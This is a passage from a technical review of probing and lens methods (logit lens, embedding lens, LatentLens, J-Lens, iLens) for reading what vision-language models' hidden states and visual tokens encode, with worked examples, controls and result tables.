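Here $H_q$ is the probe's average loss on new examples. If plates are white or blue equally often, $H(Z)$ is one bit. A probe with an average loss of 0.3 bits then shows that the state contains at least 0.7 bits of information about the colour, and a more powerful probe with a loss of 0.1 bits shows that it contains at least 0.9. On this view, one should always use the best probe available, and penalising a probe for its ability to memorise makes no sense.

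The same view has an awkward consequence. According to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, computing on data cannot add information about where the data came from. For an image $x$ and the states of successive layers,

$$I(Z;x) \ge I(Z;h^1) \ge I(Z;h^2) \ge \dots$$

If the network never gives two different inputs the same states, no information is lost either, and all these quantities are equal. Pimentel and colleagues prove this for BERT, a language model, and its input sentences. For a captioner, a perfect probe would then get the same result from every layer and from the pixels. It would measure how much information photographs contain about plates and nothing about LLaVA.

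In a captioner, $h^1$ and $h^2$ must each stand for all positions of a layer together, because a single position can gain information from others through attention. This is how the colour of node A reaches the word "A" in Yoshida and colleagues' experiment. In models with DeepStack, a later layer of the language model can also contain information that the previous one lacked, because the encoder supplies more between the two layers, but it still cannot contain more than the pixels do.

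The argument is hard to accept because a trained network, unlike a camera, has learned what plates look like. Mutual information does not reflect this difference, since it is defined for an ideal reader who already knows how plates appear in pixels. Real probes have to learn this from limited data. In their own experiments, Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's states, which depend on the whole sentence, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. BERT's states also determine the word, so in theory they cannot contain less information about its part of speech than fastText's vectors do. Yet the estimate for BERT was lower in six of eleven languages, which Pimentel and colleagues attribute to finite training data. They grant that a network may make information easier to extract, and recommend that researchers define ease of extraction properly.

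*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit all the labels to someone who already has the states. A probe that needs many examples or complicated weights makes the message longer. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) measures only the information that a reader can extract from a limited amount of data. This quantity does not obey the data-processing inequality, so it can grow from one layer to the next.

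For captioning networks, ease of reading is the more relevant notion, because information that the next layer cannot extract will not reach the caption. When probe accuracy rises with depth in Qwen3-VL's image encoder, the encoder has put existing information about node A into a form that a weighted sum can pick out, without adding any new information. The review by Baker and colleagues makes much the same point about the retina.

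Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, call a model of the world inside a network "learned" only if no equally simple probe can find it in the raw input. A linear probe on pixels could probably tell snow scenes from night scenes by their brightness, so finding that distinction in a layer would not show that the network had learned it. The same probe could hardly find the colour of a plate that may be anywhere in the picture and of any size. Pixel baselines are therefore worth running for colours and scene types, where they are most likely to do well.

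### Scenes and positions

A probe trained to detect surfboards may detect the sea instead. Most photographs of surfboards show waves and most other photographs don't, so any hidden state that encodes the sea will give a good score, even if it doesn't encode the surfboard. Testing on held-out images doesn't rule this out, because they follow the same pattern. The 93–94% accuracy for people in Fedzechkina and colleagues' study could also come from such correlations. The probe could infer a person from the rest of the scene or from the question, since "Is there a surfboard in the image?" already makes a person more likely.

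Researchers can address this with a test set that breaks the pattern. For surfboards, it would include photographs of the sea with and without boards, and some of boards in garages. Where such photographs are scarce, researchers can train a second probe on a list of the other objects in each image and credit the hidden state only with what it adds beyond that list. The bag-of-objects vectors of Madhyastha and colleagues would work well as this list.

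Artificial scenes avoid most of the problem because the researcher can choose each property independently of the others, but some shortcuts can remain. In early trials by Yoshida and colleagues, probes for the colour of node A were almost perfect at certain patches because they predicted whatever colour the patch contained, without identifying node A. The researchers then added diagrams that had no node A, for which the right answer was "absent". This shortcut stopped working because the probe now had to detect whether node A was present before giving its colour.

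A probe can also succeed by using position. Photographers tend to put an animal in the middle of the picture, so a probe could do fairly well by answering "animal" for every state from a central patch. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in language models, where the property it probed for was more common among states from early positions in a chain of reasoning. One of its controls gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by identifying the state's position. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, so a probe trained on the real labels can beat this control only by telling apart states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat it. For animals in photographs, the equivalent is to compare central patches that show an animal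 with central patches that don't.

### Words already in the state

Hidden states at text positions carry the words of the prompt and of the caption so far, so a probe for plates can succeed there without using any information from the photograph. In Tanti's merge architecture, it would have to succeed that way. Similarly, caption vectors are better than image vectors for identifying the object in the retrieval models because a caption usually contains the object's name.

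Fedzechkina and colleagues' probes identified the shape of the object each question asked about with 100% accuracy in all three models. But every question names the shape, so this figure shows only that the models retain the question. Colour, material and size are more informative, because the question mentions them only when they are needed to single out an object. Probes on the models' output scores were more accurate when the question mentioned a property, but still above chance when it didn't.

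In LLaVA and similar models, the simplest precaution is to probe the visual tokens, which cannot contain the words of the prompt. For text positions, one can adapt an idea from Pimentel and colleagues. They define a control function $c$ as one that throws away part of what a state contains, and the gain as what the full state offers beyond the rest:

$$G = I(Z;h) - I(Z;c(h))$$

In their experiments, $c$ kept the word and discarded its context. The gain was small even for grammatical relations between words, at most 12% (in English). For a captioner, $c$ would keep all the words so far and discard the image. In practice, one trains a probe on the hidden state and another on the words alone, and takes the difference in loss. If the probe on the state after "a white plate topped with a" predicts a sandwich no better than the probe on those six words, its success is not evidence that the state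 contains information from the photograph.

### Untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing about images or language, but its states still depend on its input. Hewitt and Liang probed an untrained recurrent network that received the same word vectors as ELMo. A linear probe for parts of speech reached 96.3% accuracy, almost the same as the 96.6% from ELMo's second layer. The two networks differed more in selectivity, which was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo. This suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words. On the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the untrained network did clearly worse, with 79.9% against 89.7% and 84.5% for ELMo's two layers.

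*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that scrambling the labels and scrambling the representations are equivalent controls as long as both are random. An untrained network is only partly random, because it still passes on much of its input. This is presumably why the two controls gave different results in Hewitt and Liang's experiment, and it is a reason to run both.

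Image networks should show a similar effect. When Madhyastha and colleagues replaced object counts with sums of random vectors, their captioner wrote almost equally good captions, so random coding alone does not necessarily make information hard to recover. A probe of an untrained captioner might therefore do fairly well on colours, but less well on objects that vary in size and position.

In a vision-language model, the researcher must also decide which part to reset. If a trained CLIP encoder feeds an untrained language model, a probe on the language model can still decode much of the information that CLIP extracted. This affects how to interpret the flat curves that Yoshida and colleagues found, because a probe that decodes the colour of node A from a visual token in the middle of Qwen3-VL's language model may succeed entirely because of the image encoder.

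### Altered meanings

Even with all these controls, the states might accurately record the parts of the input while the probe learns to work out what the parts mean together. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, found a way to test this. They trained a language model on 500,000 short programs that steer a robot around a grid with five commands: move, turn left, turn right, pick up a marker and put one down. The training text showed the grid before and after each program, but never in between. Partway through a program, probes could still predict the robot's position, the direction it faced and whether an obstacle was in front of it.

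Unlike the language model, the probes had trained on those intermediate steps. If the states contained only a list of the commands so far, a probe might have learned to carry them out. Jin and Rinard call this the syntactic record hypothesis. Random labels cannot test it because they destroy the connection between commands and positions, so even a probe that was very good at carrying out commands would fail on them.

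So they changed the meanings of the commands but kept the hidden states the same. In one version, "turn left" means turn right and vice versa. They traced every program again under the new meanings and trained a new probe to predict the new positions from the original states. A bare list of commands supports both readings equally well, so under the syntactic record hypothesis the new probe should do as well as the old one. If the states already contain the robot's position under the true meanings, the new probe has to convert it to the position under the new meanings and should do worse. The scores below combine the accuracies for position, direction and obstacles, in per cent.

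| Probe | True meanings | Left and right swapped | All five commands reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One-layer MLP | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two-layer MLP | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did worse on altered meanings, so the states contain more than a list of commands. Swapping left and right gives the fairer comparison, since a mirrored route is just as hard to work out as the original. When all five commands change, four of them turn the robot and only one moves it, so the two tasks may differ in difficulty. The drop for the swap is small, at 1.7 to 5.9 points, but it doesn't measure the network's whole contribution, because a probe can partly succeed by reading the true route from the state and mirroring it. Stronger probes should be better at this, and they showed smaller drops.

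The control also exposed a false positive. Early in training, the language model's programs varied little, and at one point it produced the same program for every task. Probes scored well because they had few cases to learn, but they scored equally well with left and right swapped, so the comparison showed no advantage for the original meanings.

Jin and Rinard set two conditions for a fair alteration. The new meanings must come from the existing ones, so "turn left" may become "turn right" but not "jump three spaces diagonally". The way the commands combine must also stay the same.

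In captioning, simply swapping two labels tells us nothing about what the network represents. If we relabel all white plates as blue and all blue plates as white, a new linear probe can score exactly as before by exchanging two rows of $W$, whatever the network represents. Swapping left and right for the robot does more than exchange labels, because the robot's position depends on where it started and on every turn since. A captioning version of this test would therefore need a property that depends on several parts in combination.

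One could draw scenes with a cube in the middle and a coloured object on either side, and give the network a caption that begins "to the left of the cube is a" or "to the right of the cube is a". Two probes are then trained on the state at the last word. The first predicts the colour of the object on the named side. The second does the same with the meanings of "left" and "right" swapped, so it predicts the colour of the other object. If the state holds only the words and a list of coloured objects with their places, both probes should do equally well. If the network has already computed which object the phrase refers to, the second probe should do worse.

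The colours on the two sides would have to be independent of each other, and both probes would need the same form and amount of data. The network should also be about to write something other than the colour, such as the object's shape. Otherwise the colour might be in the state only because it is the next word. Li and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that no equally simple probe can recover the property from the network's output. Ordinary photographs would rarely suit this experiment, because swapping the meanings of "on" and "under" fairly would require about as many pictures of plates on sandwiches as of sandwiches on plates.

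## What do the intermediate layers say when they are decoded into words?

A probe learns from labelled photographs how a hidden state expresses "plate". A lens avoids this training by using word vectors that the language model already contains in two tables. The input table gives each word in a prompt the vector that enters the first layer, and the output table holds the vectors that the last layer uses to score possible next words. Researchers can compare the hidden state at a visual token with either table. Many entries in both tables are pieces of words, because the vocabulary splits up rarer words.

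### Two formulas and a small example

The embedding lens compares a hidden state $h$ with the input vector $e_w$ of every word $w$:

$$c_w = \frac{h \cdot e_w}{\|h\|\,\|e_w\|}$$

The lens compares two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, and returns the words with the highest cosines. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) applied this method to soft prompts, which are vectors trained to make a language model perform a task. Like visual tokens, they enter the model in place of words but match no word exactly. For prompts trained on a set of questions, about a fifth of which were about nature or science, the nearest words included "science" and "technology".

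The logit lens uses the output vectors $u_w$ instead:

$$z_w = u_w \cdot h, \qquad p(w \mid h) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

The scores $z_w$ are called logits. The model computes them the same way when it generates the next word of a caption, but only from the last layer's state at the last position. The lens computes them from the state at any layer and any position.

Suppose the hidden state over the plate is $h = (2, 1, 2)$, the vocabulary has four words, and both tables hold the same vectors, as they do in some models. The vector for "plate" is $(1, 1, 1)$, so the word's logit is $2 \times 1 + 1 \times 1 + 2 \times 1 = 5$. The two vectors have lengths 3 and about 1.73, so their cosine is $5 / (3 \times 1.73) \approx 0.96$.

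| Word | Vector | Logit | Probability | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plate | (1, 1, 1) | 5 | 66% | 0.96 |
| table | (3, 0, −1) | 4 | 24% | 0.42 |
| white | (0, 1, 1) | 3 | 9% | 0.71 |
| dog | (−1, 1, 0) | −1 | 0.2% | −0.24 |

Both lenses put "plate" first. The logit lens puts "table" second because its vector is long, whereas the embedding lens ignores length and prefers "white". If the hidden state doubles to $(4, 2, 4)$, the cosines stay the same but the logits double, and the probability of "plate" rises to 87%. (Real models usually rescale the state before this step, so lengths vary less than they do here.)

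Either lens returns a top word for any vector, even one that carries no information about the image. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) found in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* that about 40% of the visual tokens entering the language model hardly depend on the image. In LLaVA 1.5, the nearest words to two groups of these tokens were the fragments "igh" and "jav".

### Words over objects in LLaVA

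Neo and colleagues applied the logit lens to LLaVA 1.5's visual tokens at every layer and took the top word at each position. In the late layers, this word often described the patch of the photograph at that position. To measure how often, they chose 170 MSCOCO photographs, each containing an object about half as wide and a third as high as the picture. For each photograph and layer, they calculated the percentage of the object's positions at which the top word was the name of its class. The highest percentage for each photograph averaged 23.7%, and it occurred on average near the 26th of 33 layers. An object of that size would cover about 96 of the 576 patches, so its name would be the top word at about 23 of them in the best layer.

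On 253 photographs, the smaller model Qwen2-VL-2B reached only 6.5% at its best layer, around the 25th of 29. The low score could have causes other than weaker recognition. Its vocabulary is several times larger than LLaVA's, so more synonyms and spelling variants can rank first, and its hidden states may be further from the format that the output table decodes.

Some of the decoded words were more specific than a class name. In the region of one photograph showing a patterned sweater, LLaVA's states decoded to "swe", "diam" and "cross", which Neo and colleagues took to refer to the sweater and its diamond and cross patterns. In a region showing a child in a go-kart, they decoded to "look" and "gaz", presumably from "gaze". The researchers made educated guesses at the full words, and "diam" could also be the start of "diameter".

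For another photograph, the decoded words included "year" and "month" in Chinese and Korean. Neo and colleagues found this somewhat surprising because LLaVA's language model derives from the Llama family, and earlier research had found that Llama's middle layers tend to decode into English words even when the model is working in another language.

### Why the result was surprising

In a text-only language model, one would expect the logit lens to work. Training pushes the last layer's state at each position towards the output vector of the next word, and the layers before it gradually approach that target. A visual token has no such target, because LLaVA's loss counts only the words of its answers. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, express this as a gradient, which measures how the loss changes with a hidden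 state. For a visual token at position $i$,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i^{\text{last}}} = 0$$

No later layer uses the final state of the visual token over the plate, so changing that state cannot affect the caption, and training does not push it to resemble "plate". The loss does affect visual tokens at earlier layers, but only through attention from text positions, which is often weak.

Neo and colleagues suggest that language models build their output by strengthening the directions of particular words from layer to layer, and that they do the same with visual input. The same weights process text and visual tokens, so they might move the vector for a plate in an image towards the word "plate" without any training to label images. In an example from Krojer and colleagues that fits this explanation, the logit lens decoded an image patch showing the printed word "couch" as "potato",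 which is likely to follow "couch" in text but isn't what the patch shows.

If the language model strengthens word directions in this way, it may also add some of the decoded words itself. In a photograph of apples, Neo and colleagues found number words over the background, and these words remained after the researchers replaced the visual tokens there with an average token. The embedding lens can help identify words the language model has added, because it can be applied at the model's input, before any layers have run. Neo and colleagues had expected from earlier research to find nothing meaningful at the input.

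However, Fan and colleagues recovered a substantial share of MSCOCO's object labels there, in models from the LLaVA, InternVL and Qwen families. The embedding lens also recovered more labels than the logit lens in the shallow and middle layers. But their criterion was much looser than Neo and colleagues', since they counted a label if it was among the five words nearest to any visual token. In LLaVA 1.5, that allows 2,880 words per photograph.

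### What 23.7% means

The matches cannot be due to chance, because the vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries. The lens also did not learn the task from labelled examples, as a probe might have. The result is therefore good evidence that many hidden states at an object's position in the image carry information about its class, in a form that the model's own output table can decode into words.

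But the percentage is a poor estimate of how many states carry this information. If the labelled object is a person, a patch of sweater that decodes to "diam" counts as a miss, as does any synonym of the class name. The right word also counts as a miss if it comes second. *Encoded but Unused* avoids the last problem by recording a word's rank, which is one plus the number of words with higher logits. In the example above, "table" has rank 2, but it would be left out of a count of top words.

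Choosing the best layer for each photograph raises the figure. Suppose that in one photograph the class name appears at 30% of an object's positions in layer 24 and 10% in layer 27, and that in another photograph these percentages are reversed. The average over best layers is 30%, but using the same layer for both photographs gives only 20%. We also need to know the right answer to find the best layer, so the figure overstates how well the lens would do on an unlabelled photograph. But choosing the best layer can't explain the whole result, because even the best of 33 layers would almost never give the right word by chance.

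The percentage also covers only positions on the object, so it doesn't measure how often the same word appears elsewhere. If "cat" came up equally often over the sofa, LLaVA's states would contain the information that there is a cat, but not where it is. One can check this by mapping a word's probability over all the patches. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki did so for RefCOCO, a set of photographs with descriptions of particular objects, and treated the patches above the map's average as the predicted object. They then divided the area shared by the prediction and the real object by the area covered by either. Without special training, this overlap was 59.4% for LLaVA 1.5 and 63.2% for Qwen2.5-VL, so the words appear at least roughly where the objects are.

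### Training a model for the lens

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki then trained both models to produce better maps. Their additional loss uses boxes that people have drawn around objects. Let $B$ be the set of visual tokens inside the box, $O$ the set outside it, and $w$ a word for the object, such as "cat". With $h_i$ as the last layer's state at position $i$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{lens}} = -\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B}\log p(w \mid h_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{i \in O}\log\bigl(1 - p(w \mid h_i)\bigr)$$

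The first term is large when patches inside the box give "cat" a low probability, and the second is large when patches outside the box give it a high probability. The researchers added half of this loss to the usual text loss. The table compares the original models with models fine-tuned on the same data with and without the lens loss.

| Measure | Model | Original | Usual loss | With lens loss |
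|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of map and object | LLaVA 1.5 | 59.4% | 61.2% | 67.8% |
| | Qwen2.5-VL | 63.2% | 65.1% | 71.2% |
| Correct answers on whether an object is present | LLaVA 1.5 | 86.2% | 90.0% | 92.4% |
| | Qwen2.5-VL | 86.8% | 90.5% | 93.9% |
| Typical error when pointing to an object, in pixels | LLaVA 1.5 | 13.6 | 13.0 | 9.2 |
| | Qwen2.5-VL | 7.1 | 7.0 | 6.3 |

The models had trained on similar questions about whether objects were present. When Qwen2.5-VL trained only on RefCOCO, the lens loss had a smaller benefit, with an accuracy on these questions of 87.9% with it and 86.3% without it.

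In *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models*, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026) identify two weaknesses of their earlier method. Probabilities sum to one, so raising the probability of "cat" can lower that of "kitten". Visual tokens with unusually long vectors can also dominate a map, for the same reason that doubling $h$ raised the probability of "plate" in the example. They therefore use the cosine between the hidden state and the word's output vector, which combines the logit lens's table with the embedding lens's measure. This change alone raised Qwen2.5-VL's overlap on RefCOCO to 66.2% without training.

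Their new loss pulls the states over an object towards the direction of its word and pushes the other states away. The pull of a plain cosine loss fades as the angle $\alpha$ between a state and the word direction approaches zero, so they use $\cos(\alpha + 0.5)$ (in radians), which still pulls at zero. The overlap rose to 73.4%, compared with 67.9% without the added angle.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DV-SFT*, used documents, where the right label for a patch is the word printed in it. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-VL-2B had an average loss of 24.3 on these labels, while guessing evenly among the roughly 150,000 entries in its vocabulary would give about 12. Its final states over printed words therefore confidently predicted something else, as one might expect, since training had never pushed those states towards any word. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's average score on document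 questions from 80.0% to 84.1%. Adding a loss on the patch labels raised it only to 84.5%, and giving that loss too much weight made results worse.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that one label per patch is too few for ordinary scenes. *MultiModal Code-Switching* (2026) argues that labelling patches separately offers "little signal on how objects act or relate".

### Is a trained readout still evidence?

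Neo and colleagues' result was informative because LLaVA's visual tokens had not been trained to name what was in their patches. Once a model has been trained on a lens loss, a sharp map may be a product of that training, because the language model's layers then work like a very large probe trained on labelled boxes. A good map of a new photograph still shows that the model receives enough information to find the cat, but it is little evidence of how the model represented cats before the extra training.

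Both versions of the loss apply to the last layer, where the states at visual tokens have no effect on the caption. A model could in principle learn to produce "cat" at those positions without changing its captions. But the visual and text positions share weights, and the better pointing in the table suggests that the training changed more than the maps.

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki also tested whether the maps pick out patches that the model uses. They replaced the visual tokens with the highest cosines, as many as the object covered, with an average patch vector. The model's accuracy in locating the described object fell from 91.8% to 77.4%, but only to 87.6% when they replaced the same number of random patches. The highlighted patches evidently matter, but a separate object detector would have picked out much the same ones, so the test doesn't show that the model uses the "cat" direction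 in the patches' hidden states.

A control task in the style of Hewitt and Liang would help in interpreting these maps. One could train the decoder to output "violin" for patches over cats and "Tuesday" for patches over dogs. If the resulting maps were as sharp as the original ones, the sharpness of the originals would not be evidence that the model had already linked cats with "cat".

Words left out of the training provide better evidence. After training on RefCOCO with the cosine loss, Qwen2.5-VL also produced better maps for 24 kinds of objects that have no matching MSCOCO category, including lemons, red foxes and grand pianos. The average overlap rose from 33.5% to 51.6%, but only to 35.2% with the usual loss alone. The lens training had not taught the model to connect pictures of lemons with "lemon", so most of that connection must come from its earlier training.

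## Why do decoding methods disagree about the same layer?

In the early and middle layers of several models, the embedding lens recovered more object labels than the logit lens did. What a layer seems to contain therefore depends partly on the vectors it is compared with. Krojer and colleagues decoded visual tokens from 15 vision-language models with three lenses and counted a token as interpretable if the resulting words fitted the image. Averaged over models and layers, 24% of tokens were interpretable with the logit lens, 32% with the embedding lens, and 68% with a new method, LatentLens. The hidden states were the same each time, so the differences come from the lenses and the way of counting.

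### Comparing image patches with words in context

The two older lenses each use one vector per word. But inside a language model, the state for a word changes from layer to layer and depends on the words before it. "Glasses" starts from the same input vector in "a man wearing glasses" and "a tray of wine glasses", but its later states differ. LatentLens compares visual tokens with these context-dependent states.

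Krojer and colleagues ran each language model on 2.99 million short descriptions of image regions from the Visual Genome dataset. They stored the states of the words at eight layers, keeping at most 20 per layer for each vocabulary entry. LatentLens then compares a visual token from any layer with the stored states from all eight layers by cosine similarity, and returns the closest ones with the phrases they come from. For a patch of a church tower, one of the closest was the state of "clocks" in "large tower with clocks".

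A visual token's closest text states often came from a later layer than the token itself. Visual tokens just entering the language model mostly resembled text states from around layers 8 to 16, a pattern that Krojer and colleagues call the "Mid-Layer Leap". They suggest that the image encoder has already combined information from across the picture, so a visual token starts at a stage that text reaches only after several layers. Visual tokens also changed little within the nine models that the researchers built by training only a connector between an existing encoder and an existing language model. Their cosine similarity to their input state often stayed above 0.8 until the middle layers, while for text it often fell below 0.4 by layer 4.

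If this is right, the embedding lens compares visual tokens with text at too early a stage, and the logit lens does so at too late a stage. The logit lens made fewer than 25% of tokens interpretable in the lower layers of all nine models, but 60–80% at layers 24 and 30 of the three built on the language model OLMo. Averaging over all layers therefore lowers its score by including layers where nobody expected it to work well.

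Adding a small trained correction to the logit lens at each layer, as the tuned lens does, didn't improve it. The correction turns an early state into one that gives the same word probabilities as the last layer. For OLMo with the CLIP encoder, the share of interpretable tokens fell from 34% with the logit lens to 25% with the tuned lens, compared with 72% for LatentLens. A likely reason is that the correction imitates the last layer's output, which need not mean anything at a visual token.

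### What the judge accepted

Krojer and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify tokens as interpretable or not. For each token, they gave it the five closest words and the image, with a red box around the token's patch and the eight neighbouring patches. A token counted as interpretable if at least one of the words named something visible in the box, an idea related to something in the box, or something elsewhere in the image.

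The researchers labelled 1,020 cases themselves, and the judge agreed with them on 84.4%. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge and the researchers had assigned labels at random in the same proportions. Kappa was 0.68, which implies a $p_e$ of about 51%. The judge is therefore a reasonable substitute for the researchers, but both applied the same generous rule. About 35% of the matching words named nothing visible in the box. The most common "related ideas" were "foreground" and "background", which fit some part of almost any photograph.

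The 68% score is hard to interpret without knowing how a lens scores when there is little to find. Krojer and colleagues did not test random vectors or an untrained language model, but two of their other experiments come close. In one, only 11.7% of the tokens from a connector between CLIP and OLMo passed after 100 of 12,000 training steps, so the judge doesn't accept everything. In the other, they trained a connector only to identify whether an object was at the top or the bottom of the picture. Its tokens still passed 38% of the time, compared with 72% after training on captions, and the words that passed were a few generic ones such as "upper" and "background". A good part of a high score can therefore come from words that give little information about the patch. A direct test would be to show the judge words decoded from a different photograph.

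The lenses also differ in which words they can return. LatentLens can return only words that people have used to describe pictures, about 27,000 vocabulary entries. The logit lens can return anything in the whole vocabulary, including fragments of program code such as "CascadeType". This difference could explain some of the gap between 68% and 24%, and limiting all three lenses to the same words would show how much. LatentLens's score also depends surprisingly little on having millions of descriptions. In three of the models, it still made 58% of tokens interpretable with a random 0.1% of its stored states, compared with 72% with all of them.

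The judge saw only the matching words, not the phrases around them. The researchers examined 50 phrases whose matching word had passed and found the context helpful in 64% and misleading in 8%. Even a helpful phrase contains details that come from the collection of descriptions. If a patch matches "clocks" in a phrase about gold clocks, the patch's state may contain nothing about gold.

### Hub neighbours

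LatentLens did worst on two of the larger models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, where only 33–35% of tokens passed. Krojer and colleagues reported in a November 2026 correction to their paper that, in these two models and Qwen2-VL-7B, a few stored text states, called hubs, had become the nearest neighbours of most visual tokens, whatever the image showed.

An invented example shows one way this can happen. An image patch of a plate has the state $(10, 1)$, and a patch of a table has the state $(10, -1)$. The stored text states are $(1, 1)$ for "plate", $(1, -1)$ for "table" and $(10, 0)$ for an unrelated word. Both patches have a cosine of 0.995 with the unrelated word and 0.77 with the correct one, because the large first number, which all visual tokens share, dominates the comparison. Subtracting the average visual state, $(10, 0)$, from the patches and the average text state, $(4,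 0)$, from the words changes the ranking. The plate patch becomes $(0, 1)$, with a cosine of 0.32 with "plate", 0 with the unrelated word and −0.32 with "table".

The correction subtracts the mean from every number in the states and divides by its standard deviation, separately for visual tokens and text. With it, 50–80% of tokens in the three models passed at every layer. The lens had caused the low scores, and someone who trusted them would have concluded that these models represent images in a less word-like way than smaller ones.

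Hubs might also affect the Mid-Layer Leap. In the model that combined Qwen2 with the SigLIP encoder, the nearest text states came from layer 16 regardless of the visual token's layer. A few hubs at layer 16 would produce the same pattern. Krojer and colleagues found no systematic evidence that a few unusually large dimensions dominated the cosine similarities, but that is a separate problem from hubs.

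### Using the rest of the model as a decoder

All the lenses so far compare a state with a stored vector. One can also ask what the model's remaining layers would make of the state. The logit lens skips these layers altogether. The Jacobian lens, or J-Lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaces them with a single matrix for each layer $l$:

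$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h^{\text{last}}_{t'}}{\partial h^{l}_{t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Gurnee and colleagues compute how much a small change in the state at position $t$ would change the last layer's state at the same or a later position $t'$. They average this over positions and 1,000 prompts, multiply a hidden state by the result and decode the product with the output table. The top words are those the state makes the model more likely to say, now or later, in an average context. The readouts are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, and the basic method covers only words that are single entries in the vocabulary.

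Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) copies the hidden state into a second prompt and runs the remaining layers in full. The second prompt might be a list that repeats each word, so that the model continues the pattern by naming whatever the copied state represents. But the model can also draw on the second prompt. *iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) tested Patchscopes on arithmetic problems such as (2 + 3) × 4, where the targets included the intermediate result, 5. Patchscopes scored 62% on each of three Qwen models, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Such close agreement would be odd if the score reflected what each model had worked out. One possible explanation is that the second prompt made the models likely to output numbers.

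Their own method, iLens, removes the second prompt. It sends one state through the remaining layers alone, with attention to all other positions blocked. Attention normally takes a weighted average over positions, and with only one position left, that position gets a weight of exactly 1. Leaving out the rescaling steps, each layer computes

$$u = v_{l-1} + w_l\,A_l(v_{l-1}), \qquad v_l = u + w_l\,F_l(u)$$

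where $v$ starts as the chosen hidden state, $A_l$ is the attention step restricted to that state, and $F_l$ is the feed-forward step. The output table decodes the final $v$. The weight $w_l$ is 1 for the first 80% of the model's depth and then falls steadily to 0.01, because the last layers tend to turn a state into a guess at the next word. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues kept $w_l$ at 1 in two tests on text, iLens became better at predicting the next word and worse at recovering the intended concept.

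Pass@10 compares the decoders on visual tokens. A decoder passes if the right word is among its top ten for at least one of the object's visual tokens. The table shows the percentage of passes for Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged over layers. The shapes and colours come from CLEVR's artificial scenes, the objects from MSCOCO, and the attributes and actions from Visual Genome.

| Decoder | Shape | Colour | Object | Attribute | Action | Average |
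|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding lens | 3.7 | 3.3 | 11.1 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| J-Lens | 16.7 | 10.1 | 24.4 | 9.3 | 6.0 | 13.3 |
| Logit lens | 28.8 | 14.6 | 38.8 | 13.9 | 9.6 | 21.1 |
| Patchscopes | 26.5 | 17.5 | 51.9 | 25.3 | 4.5 | 25.1 |
| iLens | 77.6 | 59.3 | 77.1 | 40.4 | 18.9 | 54.7 |

The size of iLens's lead depends on the model. On Qwen3.5-9B, iLens averaged 60.7% and Patchscopes 57.5%. J-Lens did worse than the logit lens on Qwen3-VL-8B but much better on Qwen3.5-9B (38.8% against 23.6%). A poor result from one decoder on one model is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

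The shape and colour columns are less informative than they look. CLEVR has only three shapes and eight colours, so a decoder that listed all eight colour names for every patch would score 100% on colour. The instruction to describe the objects' shape and colour also came before the image, so the visual tokens could attend to it, which may have made shape and colour words more likely everywhere. iLens gave the right colour an average probability of 9%, below the 12.5% of an even guess among eight, although other words took up some of the remaining probability. Comparing the right colour's probability with those of the other seven would be more informative. The object column is better evidence, because MSCOCO has 80 categories and the instruction named none of them.

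### Reading a concept or computing it

iLens found MSCOCO objects early. On average, the right word first appeared at 14% of Qwen3-VL-8B's depth, compared with 41% for the logit lens. It would be natural to conclude that the model recognises objects earlier than the logit lens suggests, but a decoder that uses the model's later layers may do some of the recognising itself.

One of Banayeeanzade and colleagues' text tasks illustrates the problem with the prompt "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is", where the concept to recover is Mars. Suppose "Mars" normally first appears in the model's state at layer 20, and the state at layer 10 contains only "fourth planet from the Sun". If we start iLens at layer 10, the state still passes through layer 20, which may turn the description into "Mars". The readout for layer 10 would then be "Mars", even though the state at that layer doesn't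 contain it. Similarly, an early visual token might contain only stripes, four legs and grass, and the later layers might turn these into "zebra".

The ambiguity is greatest at the model's input, because there iLens runs nearly the whole language model on a single vector from the image encoder. If the output is "zebra", the vector contained enough information to identify a zebra, but a powerful enough probe could also identify one from the raw pixels.

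iLens does have two advantages over a powerful trained probe. Nobody fitted its weights to the labels, so it cannot have memorised them, and those weights belong to the model under study. The second advantage is smaller than it seems for visual tokens, which normally affect the caption only through attention from text positions. iLens blocks that route and follows the visual token to the end instead, where the model would have ignored it. Its successes are good evidence of what the model's weights can extract from one isolated state, and weaker evidence of what they do extract when the model writes a caption.

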